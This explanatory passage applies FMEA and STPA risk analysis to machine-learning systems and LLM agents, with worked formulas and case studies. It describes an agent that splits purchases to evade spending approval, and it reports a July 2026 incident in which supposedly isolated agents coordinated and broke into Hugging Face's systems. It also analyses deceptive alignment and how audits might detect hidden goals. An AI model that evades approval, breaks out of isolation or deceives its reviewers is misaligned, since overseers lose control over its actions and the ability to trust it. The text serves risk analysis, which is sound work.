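Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate the risk that remains after controls. Their formula resembles the criticality number in FMECA, though they do not derive it from there:

R = F · Rᵢ · E · S · A / K

- F is the frequency of the threat.
- Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system.
- E is how easily it can exploit a weakness.
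- S is the severity of the final consequence.
- A is the extent to which the damage spreads.
- K is the effectiveness of the controls, calculated as the probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

K is a clearer measure than a detection rating because the team has to state what would happen without the control. For a bank's agent that processes loan documents, Karim and colleagues calculate K = 1.339 and a 22.3% probability of catastrophe with the controls, which implies about 30% without them. These values come from assumed rates in a simulation of only 0.75 seconds, which is very short for a loan application. The resulting score of 966,412 has no unit, and Karim and colleagues say it is suitable only for comparisons.

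They also acknowledge that they treat the factors in the numerator as independent. The payment agent shows what can go wrong. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 test invoices were for €500 and 300 were for €20,000, and three of the six errors occurred in each group. The average error rate is 0.2% and the average invoice is €2,450, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of €4.90 per payment. The correct figure is

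(3 × €500 + 3 × €20,000) / 3,000 = €20.50

The first calculation is too low by a factor of four because the agent's error rate is higher for large invoices (3 in 300, or 1%) than for small ones (3 in 2,700, or 0.11%). Calculating the risk for each group and then adding the results corrects this.

Controls have the same problem, as on the casting line, where the camera and the pressure test tended to miss the same cracks. Karim and colleagues allow multiplying the controls' K values as an approximation if the controls act separately, but warn that overlapping controls need a joint analysis. If two controls each stop 80% of wrong payments, each has K = 5, and multiplying gives K = 25, meaning 4% get through. But if both stop all the obvious errors, which make up 60% of the total, and each independently stops half of the rest, each control still stops 80% overall, while together they let through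 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, so the combined K is 10.

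## Failures that analysis component by component misses

Every worksheet row so far begins with one thing going wrong, such as a missed crack or a payment to the wrong account. The analyst assumes that everything else works. The main objection to FMEA is that some harm does not begin this way:

- Interaction: every part does what its designers intended, but together the parts cause harm.
- Combination: two failures are harmless separately and dangerous together.
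- Feedback: a component's outputs change the inputs that it receives later.
- Unlisted states: the system gets into a condition that nobody described, so the worksheet has no row for it.

Combinations of failures are too numerous to list. A worksheet of 100 failures has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. MIL-STD-1629A calls for analyzing pairs only where the first failure is undetectable, but with a learned component, that could apply to much of the worksheet.

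### A website on which no component fails

In this invented example, a health website shows two kinds of article, on home remedies and on when to see a doctor. A model decides how much of the front page each kind gets. Readers click on 10% of the remedy articles they see and 9% of the doctor articles. Every week, the developers retrain the model on the latest clicks, and it gives each kind of article the same share of the page as it had of the clicks. If remedies have a share s of the page this week, their share next week is

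s′ = 0.10s / (0.10s + 0.09(1 − s))

The ratio of remedy articles to doctor articles therefore grows by a factor of 10/9 every week:

| Retrainings | Remedy articles | Doctor articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 89% | 11% |
| 52 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

After a year, a reader with chest pain will almost never see an article that recommends seeing a doctor, even though the readers' interests have not changed. The log contains every click, the model reproduces the click shares exactly, and the page displays what the model specifies. Developers who test each version on clicks held back from the same week find no error, because those clicks came from the same page.

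An FMEA of the log, the model and the page has no row for this loop. A process FMEA could include the row "team trains on clicks without allowing for how often each article appeared". But somebody would have to notice the loop before writing that row, and a list of components doesn't prompt the team to look for it.

### VDA's verdict

VDA accepts much of the objection. Its non-binding guide of November 2025 describes 15 risk analysis methods. According to the entry on FMEA, the method does not guarantee completeness and leaves out risks from undetected, unmodelled and unspecified states. VDA considers this especially important for software, where state changes can be complex and new behaviour can emerge.

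The guide's rule for when to stop has the same gap. Under this rule, an FMEA is complete once the team has assessed all relevant functions and no unmanaged risk remains. The health website could pass with doctor articles at 0.4% of the page, because nobody had listed their share as a function.

VDA still recommends FMEA for quality assurance and functional safety. It refers readers to ISO 21448 for unsafe behaviour without a malfunction and to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for interactions. Neither ranks risks numerically, so a team that wants an RPN after an STPA also has to carry out an FMEA.

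STPA works from the top down:

1. The team names the losses it wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, by what commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, it considers when the command would be unsafe: if it is missing, wrong, too early, too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time.
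4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about and writes requirements to prevent it.

For the health website, the diagram would show a loop that a list of components hides, with one arrow from the model to the page and another from the readers' clicks back to the model. An unsafe command would be "model reduces the share of doctor articles although interest in them has not fallen". This could happen because the feedback contains clicks but not how often each article appeared.

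### Comparing FMEA with STPA

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who deal with the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique as the example for STPA, and about ten minutes discussing it.

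One research scientist called FMEA "very agnostic to the socio-technical context at first glance". Another said that a large model is hard to break down because its functions have no clear boundaries inside it. Participants had similar trouble with STPA, finding it difficult to draw a control structure for a model. They liked that STPA starts from the people affected, but an ethicist warned that the diagram would replace social conditions with inadequate stand-ins. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, so the interviews are better evidence of what newcomers find difficult than of which failures the methods miss.

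In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani and most of the same colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image system, drawing on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight developers and evaluators:

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe commands from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a film-maker | 11 | 9 |
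| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal, but the kinds of problem differ. Both methods revealed filters that remove too much or too little. For example, a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that one team might send its filtering requirements to another too late, or that the product team never sees how the filter affects the finished images.

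Part of this difference comes from the rows that the researchers chose. For the training data, their FMEA started from six filtering steps and had no step in which teams agree on requirements. The ML FMEA has one, with a row for late requests. STPA still has an advantage, because its diagram includes the teams from the start and nobody has to remember to add them. The same researcher led all six analyses, spending 10 to 12 hours on each, so ideas could easily have carried over from one method to the other. The researchers also checked their results against the literature rather than a record of actual failures.

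Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, concluded that the two methods deliver similar results. They applied FMEA to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react, and compared the results with their earlier STPA of the same system. But they assumed a simple version of the object detection, and the system has only three controllers, so the case is a weak test of whether FMEA misses failures caused by complex interactions.

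*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) is more critical of FMEA, describing it as inadequate for hazards caused by faulty interactions, software failure or human error. An STPA of a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands and 129 unsafe scenarios. These counts don't show what FMEA would have missed, because that would require an FMEA of the same vehicle for comparison.

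### Groups of language-model agents

An agent that works alone can already fail in many ways, and further failures arise when several agents depend on one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six failure modes for groups of agents under the control of one organisation. Each comes with an invented example:

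| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents buy materials, reschedule the factory and book lorries |
| Communication failures | One agent reports that a fragile substation is "stable", another announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss a new kind of fraud |
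| Conformity bias | One agent favours social-media advertising, and the others agree instead of proposing alternatives |
| Deficient theory of mind (agents do not allow for what others know or will do) | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which kills the demand |
| Mixed motive dynamics | One agent has to keep products in stock and another has to keep spending on stock low, so they undo each other's work |

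An ordinary worksheet can record the misread chart, because one agent fails and the error spreads. The five fraud-detection agents are another case of safeguards that miss the same things. But in the substation and pricing examples, each agent does its own job reasonably well. The substation is stable in the engineering sense, and a higher price is a sensible response to higher demand if nobody else is reacting to the same forecast.

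The last example is less clear-cut. The spending agent requires approval for orders over $10,000, so the stock agent splits larger purchases into orders of at most $9,999. A $60,000 purchase becomes seven orders, none of which needs approval. An analyst could call this a failure of the stock agent, but only if its specification forbids splitting orders.

Most of these names belong in the cause column, as with the older catalogues. For the pricing example, a usable failure mode would be "agents order stock for a price that no longer applies", with the pair of agents as the item. Five agents form 10 pairs and 20 agents form 190, so the team should start with pairs that share a resource or react to the same information.

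Reid and colleagues do not rate severity or give failure rates. They recommend testing in simulation first, then in isolated tests, then in a limited pilot, and finally in full use with monitoring. They warn that closer supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems. Because simulation differs from reality, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the simulation produced no failures, the team should instead multiply the upper bound from the rule of three. For example, a factor of five would turn a bound of 1% into 5%.

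In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another, coordinated during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A worksheet for a single agent could have listed "agent attacks a system outside the test", but it probably would have had no row for hundreds of agents organising through a channel nobody had planned.

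### The row for "deceptive alignment"

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use FMEA for a much more speculative failure. Deceptive alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend during training and testing while pursuing a different goal. The row is an illustration in a table that compares seven techniques:

| Column | Entry |
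|---|---|
| Component | Alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback |
| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | System takes harmful actions to achieve its goals |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Occurrence | Low but non-zero |
| Detection | Extremely low, "by definition" |

The listed failure mode is a cause, because it could be true even if every output so far had been correct. A better entry would be "model takes a forbidden action when no reviewer is checking", which can be counted.

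"Low but non-zero" is ambiguous, since it could mean the share of trained models that are deceptive or the chance that a deceptive model ever arises. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that historical data are lacking. They recommend formally surveying experts, with training in estimating probabilities, and updating the estimates as evidence arrives. But experts can practise only on questions with known answers, and skill at those may not carry over to deceptive models. One practitioner whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed said of future risks in general that you do not know whether they are 10% or 90% likely.

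Test results can improve the estimate only if the tests are able to reveal deception. Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model is deceptive, and d the probability that the tests would expose a deceptive model. If the tests raise no false alarms, the probability of deception after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a failure mode has a 5% chance of being present and tests would detect it 90% of the time, a clean test result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If tests would detect it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5%. So if detection really is extremely unlikely, clean results provide almost no evidence about occurrence, and the occurrence rating still rests on what the experts believed before testing.

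However, the detection rating does not follow from the definition, because other controls might still catch a model that deceives its reviewers in training. In another row of their table, Touzet and colleagues list two such barriers: interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and tests for anomalous behaviour. The rating should depend on how well these controls work. To measure this, developers could train some models to hide a goal and ask auditors to identify them. If the auditors found 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be 44% to 97%. The developers would still have to argue that planted goals are as hard to find as goals that arise by accident.

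Touzet and colleagues conclude that the "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment in further analysis and mitigation. With S = 10, O = 2 and D = 10, however, the usual RPN is 200, which is not extreme and is lower than the 280 for hairline cracks in brake castings. The case for investment rests on severity alone, so a team can make it without multiplying by occurrence and detection ratings that have little evidence to support them.

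### How far the replies go

Defenders of FMEA can reply that the item need not be a component. VDA advises teams to analyse software by its functions and logic rather than by lines of code. For the health website, a team could treat the whole site as the item, "give doctor articles at least 40% of the page" as its function, and a share below 40% as the failure mode. A weekly check of the share would catch the problem after the fourth retraining, when it falls to 39.6%.

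The row also leads to a remedy. The site could show both kinds of article equally often in a fifth of the page and train the model only on clicks from that part. The model would then settle at showing 47% doctor articles, and the whole page would show 48%. System-level rows can therefore deal with interactions and feedback, as long as someone has recognised what the whole system should do.

Pairing FMEA with a top-down method helps the team recognise failures that component-by-component analysis misses. A fault tree identifies the smallest combinations of failures that could cause a given harm, so the team does not have to check every pair of failure modes (4,950 pairs for 100 failure modes). System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies how feedback and commands between people and machines could cause the harm. *Beyond the ML Model* recommends starting STPA before FMEA, because the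 dynamics of a system are often harder to change than a component.

VDA warns that documenting an STPA takes much longer than documenting a classical analysis. Ordinary STPA can also miss hazards when a system includes learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared it with DeepSTPA, an extended version that also covers the development process and the finer functions of the model. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA gave more complete results but was more complex and took more time. Both versions depend on the diagram, so they miss any channel between agents that nobody drew, as FMEA does.

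The last remedy is to update the worksheet after incidents, and it is the only one that can add states nobody imagined. At the Würzburg radiotherapy clinic, a year of experience changed most of the 20 highest-ranked rows. But somebody has to notice the incidents, and the practitioners in the 2022 interviews said that after a launch they had no rigorous way to find social and ethical harms unless users, the media or outside auditors reported them. Users cannot report every failure. For example, a reader of the health website cannot complain about an article that never appeared. Where the first incident could be the catastrophe, as with deceptive alignment, the team has to learn from near misses and planted failures instead.
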